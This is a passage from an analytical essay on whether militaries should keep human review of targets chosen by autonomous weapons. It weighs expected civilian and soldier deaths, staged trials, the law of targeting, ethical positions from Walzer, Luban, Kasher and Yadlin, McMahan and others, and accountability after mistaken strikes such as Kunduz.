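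Supporters of the check can reply that removing it by mistake is far worse than keeping it too long. In the example, two months with a bad machine cause 140 extra deaths, more than the whole year of needless waiting does. The force also knows roughly how many people die with the check in place, whereas a bad machine could kill many more than 90 if all its copies failed at once. The people most at risk from a bad machine are civilians, who had no say in using it.

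This is a good reply when a bad machine is a serious possibility. It gets weaker as evidence for a good machine grows, and it fails if the force isn't using the delay to learn anything. A deadline would help. After six months of testing, for instance, commanders would have to decide again and explain what they were still waiting for.

### When more testing is worth the delay

More testing saves lives only if it could change the decision. At a 1 in 10 chance of a bad machine, removing the check without further tests leads to an expected 18 deaths a month. A perfect test would let the force remove the check if the machine was good and keep it if the machine was bad. Expected deaths would then be

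0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11

so the information is worth seven lives a month.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose this one passes 90% of good machines and 20% of bad ones. If the force removes the check only after a pass, expected deaths are 13.3 a month, so the test still saves 4.7 lives a month compared with immediate removal. Keeping the check during two months of testing leads to an expected four extra deaths, but the test saves more lives than that in the first month afterwards. This assumes that a force that removed the check immediately would never discover on its own that the machine was bad.

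The same test would be useless if the chance of a bad machine were only 1%. A failed test would raise that chance to about 7%, still below 1 in 8. The force would remove the check whatever the result, so the two-month delay would have caused deaths without any benefit.

The choice of trials can matter more than their number. One picture of a bus with luggage on its roof would have exposed the fault that 3,000 ordinary scenes might have missed. Testers should therefore spend much of their time looking for mistakes that would change the decision, such as attacks on crowded vehicles. But they can't use those scenes to estimate the average error rate, because they chose them for being unusual.

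### Removing the check in stages

A force can also learn whether the machine is good or bad by removing the check in one place first. Suppose it does so for a month in one of ten equally busy sectors. Total deaths across the ten sectors are 19 if the machine is good and 27 if it is bad, compared with 20 if the check stays everywhere.

This trial can be worthwhile even when removing the check everywhere would be a mistake. If there is a 20% chance that the machine is bad, removing the check everywhere results in 26 expected deaths. The trial results in 20.6, only 0.6 more than keeping the check everywhere. If the trial reveals which kind of machine the force has, expected deaths fall to 12 in each later month.

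If the chance of a bad machine is 10%, full removal has a lower expected death toll in the first month than the trial, 18 compared with 19.8. But if the machine is bad, the trial limits deaths to 27, compared with 90 under full removal. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, similarly argue that using a car of uncertain safety may be tolerable if experience on the road quickly reduces the uncertainty.

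The force should decide beforehand what would end the trial. In the trial sector, it should expect 0.8 civilian deaths from a good machine and 8.8 from a bad one. If deaths came independently and one at a time, restoring the check after the fourth death would wrongly stop a good machine about 1% of the time and fail to stop a bad one about 2% of the time. But real deaths come in clusters, since one strike can kill a whole family, so a single mistake by a good machine could end the trial. The rule also works only if somebody counts the dead quickly and reliably.

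How fast a force should expand a weapon's use depends partly on how much it trusted the weapon beforehand. Bishop and colleagues calculated this effect for systems that may have no dangerous fault. If an assessor starts out 92% confident that there is no such fault, 1,000 uses without an accident justify 95% confidence that about 5,000 more will also be accident-free. If the assessor starts out only 50% confident, the same record justifies that confidence for about 200 more. The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, so it suits a gun guarding a ship much better than a drone over a city.

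Civilians in the trial sector bear most of the risk that the weapon is unreliable, though nobody has asked them to accept that risk. A force can start in an area with few civilians, but a clean record there is weak evidence of how the weapon will perform on crowded streets.

A force can also reverse a trial only if it keeps the means to do so. ARI warns that militaries come to depend on systems once they are in the field, and that limits then become harder to impose. If the force has dismissed its reviewers, it can't restore their check immediately. Richard and colleagues recommend treating the decision to field a system as a continuing one, with conditions under which the approval expires and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. They also suggest keeping an unchanged copy of the approved system, giving it some of the same inputs as the one in use, and comparing their outputs. This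 should show how far the system in use has drifted, but not whether both copies are making the same mistake.

### When experts disagree

After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, whereas managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Scharre notes that NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests that the engineers were closer.

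Disagreement between experts doesn't always change the decision. If one expert thinks there is a 2% chance that the machine in the example is bad and another thinks 6%, both would remove the check if they wanted to minimise expected deaths, because both estimates are below 1 in 8.

Suppose one expert says 2% and the other 25%. The simple average is 13.5%, just above 1 in 8, so the force keeps the check. Another common method averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives about 7.6%, so the force removes the check. The simple average makes sense if one of the experts is probably right and nobody knows which. The second method gives more weight to an expert who is nearly certain, which is a problem if that expert is overconfident.

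Before averaging the experts' estimates, the force should find out why they differ. The more worried expert may have seen the software fail on a loaded bus, in which case the other needs to know. If both have the same information, the accuracy of their estimates for earlier weapons may show whose deserve more weight. The force should also consider their interests, since a manager under pressure to deliver has reason to underestimate the error rate, and an official who would be blamed for an accident has reason to overestimate it.

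If the two experts still disagree, each can predict the result of a trial before it starts. In the one-sector trial, the first should expect an average of about one civilian death and the second nearly three. Both agree, however, that a bad machine would probably kill about nine. This prediction is more useful than the averages because it lets them agree on when to stop the trial without agreeing on how likely the machine is to be bad.

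## How much risk soldiers must accept to spare civilians

Experts who agree about a weapon's error rate can still disagree about whether to use it. Suppose a force knows that, over the next month, having a human check every target will save three civilians but lead to one soldier's death, because the enemy will use the delay to fire first. If every death counts equally, the check saves two lives overall and the force should keep it. The law of war is less definite, and philosophers disagree about how much risk a state may ask the soldier to bear.

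### The law of targeting

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one, but it sets no threshold for how much doubt is enough. If any doubt were enough, soldiers could hardly ever fire. But the rule of minimising expected deaths seems too permissive, since it would let the guards in the checkpoint example shoot a driver who was 75% likely to be harmless.

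When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only in cases of substantial doubt and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained such a presumption. Since it revised its law of war manual in July 2023, American commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

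An appendix to Luban's *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011) lists the precautions that Article 57 requires. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and tactics that minimise harm to civilians, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A human check is one way to verify a target.

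The principle of proportionality forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It covers harm to people and property near a lawful target, so it never authorises an attack on a farmer mistaken for a fighter.

### Whether danger to soldiers makes a precaution infeasible

How much risk soldiers must accept to check a target depends largely on the meaning of "feasible". During the treaty negotiations, some delegations took it to mean whatever was practically possible, considering everything relevant to the success of military operations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found this too broad, because an army could then neglect its humanitarian duties whenever they hindered military success. Luban thinks the drafters left the word vague because governments never agreed on its meaning.

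Comparing old and new satellite pictures of the school in Minab was feasible by any definition, since it would have endangered no soldiers. A separate check before every launch from a ship under missile attack is probably not feasible if it makes the ship eleven times as likely to be hit. The dispute is about cases between these two, such as the check that results in one soldier's death.

Lawyers also disagree about where soldiers' safety belongs in the analysis. Luban counts force protection (measures that reduce the danger to one's own soldiers) as part of an attack's military advantage. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how the law applies to cyber warfare, reports that most of its experts rejected this approach in the situation they were discussing. They would consider the preservation of one's own forces only when deciding which precautions are feasible.

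Whether soldiers' safety counts as military advantage can decide a case. If soldiers bomb a house instead of searching it, they may save two of their own but kill a family inside. If the soldiers' safety counts, it can help justify the family's deaths. On the Tallinn majority's view, the danger might excuse the soldiers from searching the house, but they would still have to justify the deaths by the value of the target itself.

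Luban infers from the proportionality rule that an attacker may not cause more than one additional civilian death for each soldier saved. Under this limit, the force in the opening example would have to keep its check, because removing the check would kill three civilians to save one soldier. But the treaty does not state this limit.

In *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, Bohrer and Osiel (2013) find that international law is unclear about force protection. They argue that proportionality means different things for a soldier in a firefight, a commander planning an operation and a government going to war. In one of their examples, a company learns that the enemy is holding one of its soldiers in a house with an elderly couple, who will probably die in the crossfire if the company attempts a rescue. If saving the soldier counts as the only military advantage, Luban's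 limit appears to forbid the rescue, and many soldiers would find that hard to accept.

### Whether the law requires a human to judge

Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law does not require human judgement in targeting decisions. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis that a machine may one day carry out as well as a person or better. The article applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which covers every level of command. It therefore binds a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon, even if nobody sees the individual targets.

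The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make judgements that depend on the context, and that any AI system they use must leave them able to do so. According to Jensen, Germany and Greece also think that the law requires some human control. Britain argues that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable. In 2019 Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said there was "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually.

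Jensen has a strong case against a legal duty for a person to approve each strike, since the text does not mention one. His case against requiring any human judgement is weaker, because somebody has to decide how many civilian deaths would be excessive for a given military gain. A program can apply an answer only if a person has supplied it or chosen the method that produces it.

Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, would judge a weapon by how confident a commander can be that it will comply with the law, compared with a trained soldier. An ordinary landmine does badly on this test because civilians walk where armies lay mines, whereas a Phalanx gun does well at sea, where there is little for it to hit except missiles. The test is less helpful if a weapon performs as well as a soldier working alone but worse than a soldier whose targets a second person reviews.

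### The noncombatant casualty value

For years the US military set a "noncombatant casualty value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher approval for a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq the value was 30, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve strikes above it. The New York Times reported that year that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all had received approval. In 2016 USA Today reported that commanders fighting Islamic State could accept up to 10 expected civilian deaths in some areas. The military has since dropped the value from its targeting doctrine.

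The value determined who had to approve a strike. It did not set a maximum number of deaths or define how many civilian lives equalled one soldier's. An attack expected to kill 29 civilians still had to be proportionate, which it might be if the target was a major headquarters but not if it was a single sentry.

An explicit limit on expected civilian deaths lets officials argue about the number and see what happens when they change it. But it can also make officers complacent. An officer whose estimate of 28 deaths is under the limit has less reason to look for a smaller bomb than one who must justify every expected death.

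The value did not prevent mistaken identity, because planners assumed they had identified the target correctly when they estimated civilian deaths. Staff who took the school in Minab for a naval building would probably have expected few civilian deaths, or none, so even a value of zero might not have stopped them. A better estimate would include the chance of a mistake. If there is a 5% chance that a building is a school with 100 people inside, that possibility alone adds up to five expected deaths to the estimate.

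### Walzer and the cellar door

Luban retells an example from the political theorist Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), an influential book on the ethics of war. Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War, had to clear French cellars by throwing in grenades, in case German soldiers were hiding there. Before each throw he shouted a warning so that any civilians could come out. The shout was a kind of human check because it let him find out whom he was about to kill, but it also gave any Germans inside a chance to shoot him.

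Walzer revised the doctrine of double effect, which permits soldiers to cause civilian deaths they foresee but don't intend, provided the deaths are not excessive. A soldier can satisfy this too easily by doing what he was going to do anyway and merely not wanting the civilians to die. Walzer therefore also requires soldiers to try to avoid killing civilians, even at some risk to themselves. Walzer (2020) points out in *Proportionality and Responsibility* that even warning civilians puts soldiers at risk, because enemy soldiers hear the warning too.

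Soldiers do not have to take suicidal risks or make their mission impossibly difficult. Within those limits, Walzer would very probably accept a check that saves three civilians for each soldier who dies because of it.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) describes a stricter traditional view that soldiers must accept extra risk up to the point where the mission would fail. The article objects that this view values soldiers' lives mainly as a means of winning. The objection is fair, since a large army could lose 20 soldiers to save one civilian and still complete its mission.

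### Kasher and Yadlin's ranking

In 2005 Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, a general who later headed Israel's military intelligence, ranked the people a state should protect. Its own civilians come first, along with any other civilians under its effective control, then its soldiers, and finally foreign civilians outside its control.

Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, defend this ranking by asking how a state can justify to soldiers the risks it makes them take. Soldiers are also citizens, and in Israel often conscripts. The state can justify the danger of fighting terrorists by its duty to defend its people. But once it has warned the terrorists' neighbours to leave, Kasher and Yadlin think it has no compelling justification for putting soldiers in more danger to protect those who stay, and they call this added risk "excessive".

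Kasher and Yadlin also dispute that soldiers are always safer than civilians in battle, because the enemy aims at soldiers and plants mines for them, while civilians can often leave or take shelter. They do support precautions that don't endanger soldiers, such as the more than 150,000 warning calls Israel made during its 2008–09 offensive in Gaza.

In a 2009 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit replied that an attacking army does not have effective control of the place it is attacking, or it would have no need to attack. They also argued that warnings are not enough. Some people stay because they are old or sick, are caring for someone who is, or have nowhere to go. So an army has to find out who is still there, which will probably put soldiers at risk.

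Luban describes Margalit and Walzer's main example, in which Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, seizes an Israeli kibbutz. The hostages might be Israelis, American supporters of Israel or American protesters against it. In another version, the residents have escaped and Hezbollah has brought in Lebanese villagers as human shields. Margalit and Walzer think that soldiers retaking the kibbutz must accept the same risks in every version. They do not claim that a state owes foreigners everything it owes its citizens, and in their response to Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, they agree that the United States has no obligation to provide Afghans with health care.

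Luban distinguishes between protecting people from an enemy's violence and protecting them from one's own. A state may do more to defend its own citizens from attack than foreigners, but its soldiers owe everyone the same minimum care to avoid killing them by mistake. Similarly, a driver must be as careful with pedestrians abroad as at home.

This is a persuasive argument for a human check, which protects civilians from the force's own weapons. Kasher and Yadlin hold that terrorists who hide among civilians are mainly responsible for the danger those civilians face. That may be true of people living next to a rocket crew, but not of a farmer whose truck looks like a launcher when no fighters are nearby.

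Kasher and Yadlin argue more convincingly that Walzer's phrase "some risk" lets each officer set a different level, so a commander can't give consistent orders. But their own ranking doesn't specify how much risk soldiers must accept either. Taken literally, it would let any number of foreign civilians die to save one soldier, and they avoid this only because they also accept the proportionality rule.

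Walzer (2016) argues in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin* that one reason a democratic government can give its soldiers for the extra risk is that it is trying to avoid killing innocent people.

A letter in The New York Review of Books argued that death is an occupational risk for professional soldiers but not for conscripts. This distinction may affect what a state can fairly demand of its soldiers, but it would have the awkward result that a family's protection depends on whether the army attacking its village is professional or conscripted.

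### Luban's exchange rate

Luban compares two tactics, one of which is safer for soldiers but more dangerous for civilians. He divides the added risk to civilians by the reduction in risk to soldiers, and calls the result the risk transfer ratio. In the opening example, removing the check adds three civilian deaths and prevents one soldier's death, so the ratio is 3. If soldiers' and civilians' lives are equally valuable, soldiers should not choose a tactic with a ratio above 1.

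Luban thinks soldiers should sometimes do more than this, because they create the danger and because accepting risk is part of their profession. They might have to accept two units of risk to spare civilians one unit. He asked several US Army officers who taught ethics at West Point, and the four he quotes broadly agreed that soldiers must accept some risk for civilians. He admits the sample is small and unrepresentative.

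Luban also applies the ratio to Richards. Suppose a shouted warning gives Richards a 50% chance of injury if there are Germans in the cellar. If only one occupied cellar in ten contains Germans, his overall risk is 5%. A civilian in the cellar is certain to be hurt without a warning, so Luban calculates a ratio of 100% to 5%, or 20.

However, this calculation discounts Richards's risk by the chance that Germans are inside but does not discount the civilians' risk by the chance that civilians are inside. With one civilian in each of the other nine cellars, the expected injuries per cellar are 0.9 for civilians and 0.05 for Richards, a ratio of 18. The correction hardly matters here, but it can reverse the result. If nine cellars in ten contain Germans, Luban's method gives a ratio of about 2.2, while the corrected ratio is 0.1/0.45, or about 0.22. Shouting would then cause more injuries to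 Richards than it prevented among civilians.

A similar problem arises if the two groups differ in size. If three residents die in a town of 30,000 and one soldier dies in a company of 100, the risk is 1 in 10,000 for each resident and 1 in 100 for each soldier. The ratio of civilian to soldier harm is 3 if Luban counts deaths but 0.01 if he compares individual risks. He counts deaths in his legal argument but compares individual risks in his cellar example. Counting deaths seems better for a policy that affects a whole town. Individual risk still matters, because Luban thinks a 50% chance of injury is probably too much to ask of Richards whatever the ratio.

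Some people argue that a soldier's life should count for more because the soldier will go on to protect others. Luban replies that this is speculation, and that a dead civilian might have been a surgeon. His reply is less convincing when the soldier is an experienced drone pilot in an army that is short of them. If the pilot's death would predictably lead to more deaths from missed threats, the force should include those deaths in its estimate. But they are losses to other people and don't make the pilot's own life more valuable.

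A government might also claim that it must keep its own casualties low or voters will end the war. Luban rejects this as a reason to accept more civilian deaths, because an army would then be allowed to kill more foreign civilians if its own public was less willing to fight.

### Liability and benefit

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that the distribution of harm should depend on people's responsibility for the conflict and what they gain from the fighting, as well as on whether they are soldiers. He uses the term "priority of combatants" for the view that soldiers may put enemy or neutral civilians at risk to avoid a greater risk to themselves. On the traditional view, soldiers must accept the greater risk, up to some point.

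McMahan thinks people responsible for an unjust threat can lose their protection against harm, while people defending themselves against it keep theirs. A soldier fighting an unjust war therefore has little claim to make innocent civilians bear risks for his safety, since he should not be attacking at all.

Whether civilians benefit from an operation matters most when soldiers are rescuing them. In a hypothetical town, 100 people will die in a massacre unless foreign troops intervene. With the human check, the troops will kill two residents by mistake. Without it, they will kill five but lose one fewer soldier. The residents are much better off in either case, so their claim that a soldier should die to spare more of them is weaker than that of people in a neighbouring country who gain nothing from the intervention. They still have some claim, because the troops could rescue them and keep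 the check.

Commanders will find McMahan's approach hard to use, because nearly all of them believe their cause is just, and invaders often say they are rescuing the population. The philosopher Seth Lazar finds the approach's implications for war disturbing and defends conclusions closer to Walzer's.

Lazar also disputes that a duty not to harm strangers always outweighs a duty to protect one's own people. If it did, he argues, nobody could justify a military intervention to stop mass killing, because the intervention would also kill innocent people. Luban replies that soldiers can take more care with foreign civilians without giving up the defence of their own. That reply applies to a human check before firing as long as the delay doesn't let missiles reach the soldiers' own cities.

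### Killing under doubt

Much of this debate concerns bystanders near a real target, but a human reviewer must also catch mistakes about the target itself. The legal scholar Adil Haque argues that killing a civilian is worse than failing to save a soldier, so soldiers need stronger evidence before attacking than a count of expected deaths would require. In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), Lazar argues that killing civilians is so wrong partly because of the high risk that the victim is innocent.

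Suppose one force fires at 300 people, each 99% likely to be a fighter, while another fires at four people, each 25% likely to be one. Each force should expect to kill three innocent people. Haque and Lazar would have more reason to object to the second force, because each of its targets was probably innocent. Judged only by expected deaths, the four shots might be justified if they saved enough soldiers.

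An average error rate is not enough to decide whether to drop a human check, because a weapon with a 1% error rate may make nearly all its mistakes on a few doubtful targets. The force could let the weapon attack clear targets by itself and send doubtful ones to a person, if the software can distinguish the two.

### Strawser and unnecessary risk

In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that a commander should not order someone to take a potentially lethal risk unless it helps to achieve a good aim that safer means can't achieve. He uses this principle to defend remotely piloted drones, with people still deciding when to fire.

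The principle rules out having a drone crew review targets from a trench within enemy range if someone in a distant bunker could review them just as well. It is compatible with a check that puts a soldier at risk but saves three civilians, because that risk achieves something.

### Two checks compared

Most of these positions lead to the same answer in the opening example, because the check prevents more deaths than it causes. The table therefore adds a second check, which saves one civilian but leads to the deaths of three soldiers. It assumes that the soldiers have a just cause, that the civilians are foreigners outside the state's control who gain nothing from the mission, and that no soldier faces a suicidal risk.

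| Position | Saves three civilians, costs one soldier | Saves one civilian, costs three soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Count every death equally | Keep | Drop |
| Walzer | Keep | Unclear, because he gives no exchange rate |
| Kasher and Yadlin | Soldiers have no duty to accept the risk | Soldiers have no duty to accept the risk |
| Luban | Keep | Possibly keep, because soldiers should sometimes accept a ratio below 1 |
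| McMahan | Probably keep | Unclear |
| Haque and Lazar | Keep, especially for doubtful targets | Depends on how doubtful the targets are |
| Strawser | Keep if no safer check works as well | Look for a safer check; the principle gives no exchange rate |

If the civilians were the state's own citizens, Kasher and Yadlin would put them ahead of the soldiers in both cases. Sparing civilians may also lead to fewer additional soldier deaths than it first appears if wrongful strikes provoke further attacks, as Condra and colleagues found in Afghanistan.

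### Weights from a formula

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, tried to calculate the weights for force protection and proportionality automatically. They wanted a simulation to be able to compare large numbers of options without human input on each one.

In their invented example, a weapon operates in one of two scenarios. The first scores 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. A higher proportionality score means that an attack is more acceptable. If w is the weight on force protection and 1 − w the weight on proportionality, the first scenario ranks higher when

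15w + 4(1 − w) > 8w + 10(1 − w)

which is true when w is above 6/13, or about 0.46.

The researchers calculated the weight in three ways, using how much each score varied between simulated situations, and got 0.54, 0.07 and 0.50. The first scenario therefore wins under two methods and loses under the other.

None of these weights measures how much anyone's life matters. The method that gave 0.07 puts more weight on attributes that differ more from an expert's prior estimates, so force protection got a low weight because the simulation's results for it agreed with those estimates. The formula behind the 0.50 gives any two attributes equal weights whatever the data, except when it divides zero by zero.

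Akay and colleagues assume people have already built moral importance into the scores, and they want a commander to choose the final course of action. But they also suggest an autonomous weapon could use the approach to decide whether to fire. The weapon might then trade soldiers' safety against civilians' at a rate nobody had chosen.

### Whether being killed by a machine is a separate wrong

Some critics would oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than people, because they object to how the decision to kill is made as well as to who dies. They often argue that nobody should die without another person considering the value of their life.

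Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow the law better than soldiers, but worry that they would systematically use all the force it allows. The law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but doesn't require them to, and soldiers sometimes show mercy. In the Spanish Civil War, for example, George Orwell decided not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this freedom to hold back essential to human dignity and to humanity in war.

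The man Orwell spared was a real and lawful target, so in a count of errors he would appear only as a missed threat, and the value of the mercy would be left out. Sparing him also put Orwell's comrades at risk, since he may later have shot one of them.

One reply is that engineers could program a weapon to spare soldiers who are bathing or running away half-dressed. This might not count as mercy, because the machine would only be following a rule, but the soldier would still survive. Another is that the argument seems to apply to many older weapons. An artillery crew firing at coordinates 20 kilometres away never sees anyone it might want to spare. The argument is stronger for a drone pilot who can see a man's face than for a gun that shoots down missiles.

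If human crews kill five civilians by mistake in a month and autonomous weapons would kill two, keeping the crews leads to three more civilian deaths. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument mostly protects enemy soldiers, who might receive mercy, but the people who die as a result are civilians. Treating the dignity objection as absolute means accepting those deaths however many there are. Someone who considers it one reason among others has to decide how many extra deaths it can justify.

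Shany and Shereshevsky also consider how far their argument extends to decision-support systems. An officer who approves targets every few seconds is formally free to refuse any of them, but has little time to think about sparing someone.

### How much extra error the public accepts

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

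People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of the fully autonomous system, but this objection had almost no connection with average support across all six uses. People who expected AI to benefit society were much more supportive of both this system and military AI in general.

These results do not show how many more mistakes people would accept to keep a human in charge. The question described a defensive system fighting enemy units and did not mention civilians or error rates. The survey also took place in January 2026, the month before the Minab school strike.

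Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested the trade-off more directly in a survey experiment published in 2022. They asked American adults to compare a remotely controlled drone with an autonomous one, and varied the risk of hitting the wrong target. People tended to prefer the remotely controlled drone when the risks were equal, but support for the autonomous drone grew when it was less likely to make a mistake. This suggests that many people's objection to autonomous weapons is not absolute.

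Researchers can use such choices to estimate how much extra error someone will tolerate to keep a human in charge. Suppose the human error rate is 5%. A person who still prefers human control when the machine's rate is 3%, but switches when it falls to 2%, will accept two extra wrongful strikes in every hundred, but not three.

Most people answering these questions do not expect either weapon to be used near their homes. The nine-country survey did not include Ukraine or other countries with active war zones. A resident of Kharkiv might care less about who controls the weapon than about which arrangement is more likely to keep her family alive. She might also want a human in charge so that somebody would be answerable if the weapon killed them.

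## Who pays after a mistaken strike

Being answerable for a death can mean explaining what happened, taking the blame, going to prison, paying the family or fixing what went wrong. After many mistaken strikes, nobody does all of these.

In October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Drake's *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes the errors that led to the attack. The crew had left early without a list of protected buildings, their video feed failed, and their coordinates led to an empty field. They searched for a building that resembled the target and found the hospital. Senior officers confirmed the new location without checking their own list. The attack lasted 29 minutes and killed 42 people. It continued even though the air base at Bagram received word after twelve minutes that the building was a hospital.

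The military's investigation found human errors, equipment failures and broken procedures, but no single person who caused the disaster. Sixteen people received administrative punishments and nobody faced criminal charges. The US military said it gave families about $6,000 for each person killed.

### Why a force may skip a worthwhile check

An armed force that doesn't bear the cost of its wrongful strikes has too little reason to prevent them, just as a factory that doesn't pay for the river it pollutes spends too little on filters.

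Suppose a precaution costs k per target and lowers the chance of a wrongful strike by d. Let H be the total loss from a wrongful strike and h the part that falls on the force. The precaution is worthwhile overall if

k < dH

but it saves the force money only if

k < dh

A force that counts only its own losses will skip a precaution that costs between dh and dH, even though it is worth having.

In a hypothetical example, a second look at each target costs a military force $2,000 in staff time and lowers the chance of a wrongful strike from 2% to 1%. Each wrongful strike wastes a $100,000 missile and kills three civilians, and the force pays their families $6,000 per death. The force therefore loses $118,000 per wrongful strike, so the second look saves it an average of $1,180 per target. Since that is less than $2,000, the force skips the second look.

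Across 1,000 targets, the checks would have cost the force $2 million, saved it $1.18 million and prevented 30 deaths. The net cost would have been $820,000, or about $27,000 for each life saved, an amount few governments would refuse to spend to save one of their own citizens.

Larger payments could change the force's decision. The force would break even on the check if it paid about $33,000 per death. If it paid after only one wrongful strike in ten, the break-even payment would be about $333,000 per death.

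The same incentive lowers the firing threshold, which was 0.6 in the checkpoint example with six people in the truck and four soldiers at risk. If the force counts only a tenth of the civilian deaths, the threshold falls to 0.6/4.6, or about 0.13, and the guards will fire at trucks that are probably harmless.

Real forces do suffer some of the consequences of their wrongful strikes. These strikes can provoke attacks on soldiers, and many officers care about civilians whether or not they would be punished for harming them. A force would also have reason to hold its fire too often if it suffered the full consequences of every wrongful strike but none when a drone it failed to stop hit somebody else's city.

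### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that there may be nobody to blame if an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. He considers whether the designers, the commander who ordered its use or the machine itself should answer for it.

The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, so it seems unfair to blame them for a choice they could not predict, especially if they had warned the military about its limits. The commander decided to use the weapon but did not control which people it attacked. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and that using the weapon is unethical if there is no such person.

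One reply is that a commander can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing who will die. If tests showed that a weapon attacks two in every hundred harmless trucks, a commander who releases it on a busy road has chosen to take that risk. The commander is less to blame if the tests were good and the fault was hidden, but so is an artillery officer who unknowingly fires a defective shell. Developers can be responsible too, for example if they concealed bad test results.

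In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but they propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This would at least let victims know who had accepted responsibility, and it might lead that person to insist on better testing. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty. It could be fair to make a general who had taken every reasonable care explain the deaths and resign, but prison would be much harder to justify.

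The article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* claims that Sparrow's argument depends on an incoherent combination, a weapon that decides enough to excuse everyone else but not enough to be responsible itself. If the weapon only carries out choices that people built into it, those people share the responsibility, as they do for other institutional actions. If it really makes its own decisions, it should count as a responsible agent. The combination may not be as incoherent as the article claims, since a dog can choose whom to bite without being morally responsible. But people still hold the owner responsible for letting a dangerous dog loose.

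Kunduz is also a problem for Sparrow's argument, because people made every decision there and the investigators still could not attribute the disaster to any one of them. Autonomous weapons may make such gaps in responsibility more common. Drake thinks so, and favours a ban on developing them until someone can define when the loss of accountability outweighs the military benefit.

Criminal law deliberately leaves some mistaken strikes unpunished, because war crimes generally require intent or recklessness. Crootof (2016) argues in *War torts* that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody can or should be criminally liable in those cases.

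A human check doesn't necessarily close this gap. Coco explains that an operator who trusted a machine too much may lack the guilty mind that a conviction requires. But if the operator noticed that the machine had picked a school and let the attack go ahead anyway, that choice would be intentional.

### The operator closest to the weapon

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew to fly by hand. She argues that public accounts of such accidents tend to stress the last human error and pay less attention to the design that made it likely.

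Suppose a human-judgement requirement means that an officer must approve each strike, but the officer has ten seconds per target, sees only the software's label and must meet a quota of approvals. If a strike hits a clinic, the officer's approval will be on record. Senior commanders can then blame the officer without asking who set the quota or why the screen did not show the clinic.

However, the operator closest to the strike doesn't always take the blame. The captain of the USS Vincennes kept his career after his ship mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, while the captain of the USS Stark lost his after failing to defend his ship against an Iraqi missile attack in 1987. An officer who expects harsher punishment for missing a threat than for a wrongful strike has a personal reason to approve doubtful targets.

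Elish's idea is also compatible with some blame for operators. An officer who skips a check they had time to make deserves some of it. A fair investigator would ask what the officer could see, how much time they had, and what would have happened to them if they had refused.

Operators can suffer psychologically even if nobody blames them. The psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators for a 2014 study. About 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with estimates of 10% to 18% among troops returning from deployment. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of American drone pilots with those of pilots of crewed aircraft. Once they adjusted for differences such as age and earlier deployments, the two groups had similar rates of mental health problems.

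Both studies may underestimate the harm, since a pilot who admits to symptoms risks losing permission to fly. Neither was designed to measure the effect of killing a civilian by mistake, which might cause lasting guilt or shame without the other signs of post-traumatic stress. Removing the human check could spare reviewers some of this harm. But when operators break down, the force loses experienced people, which also gives it a direct reason to prevent mistakes.

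### What a state owes

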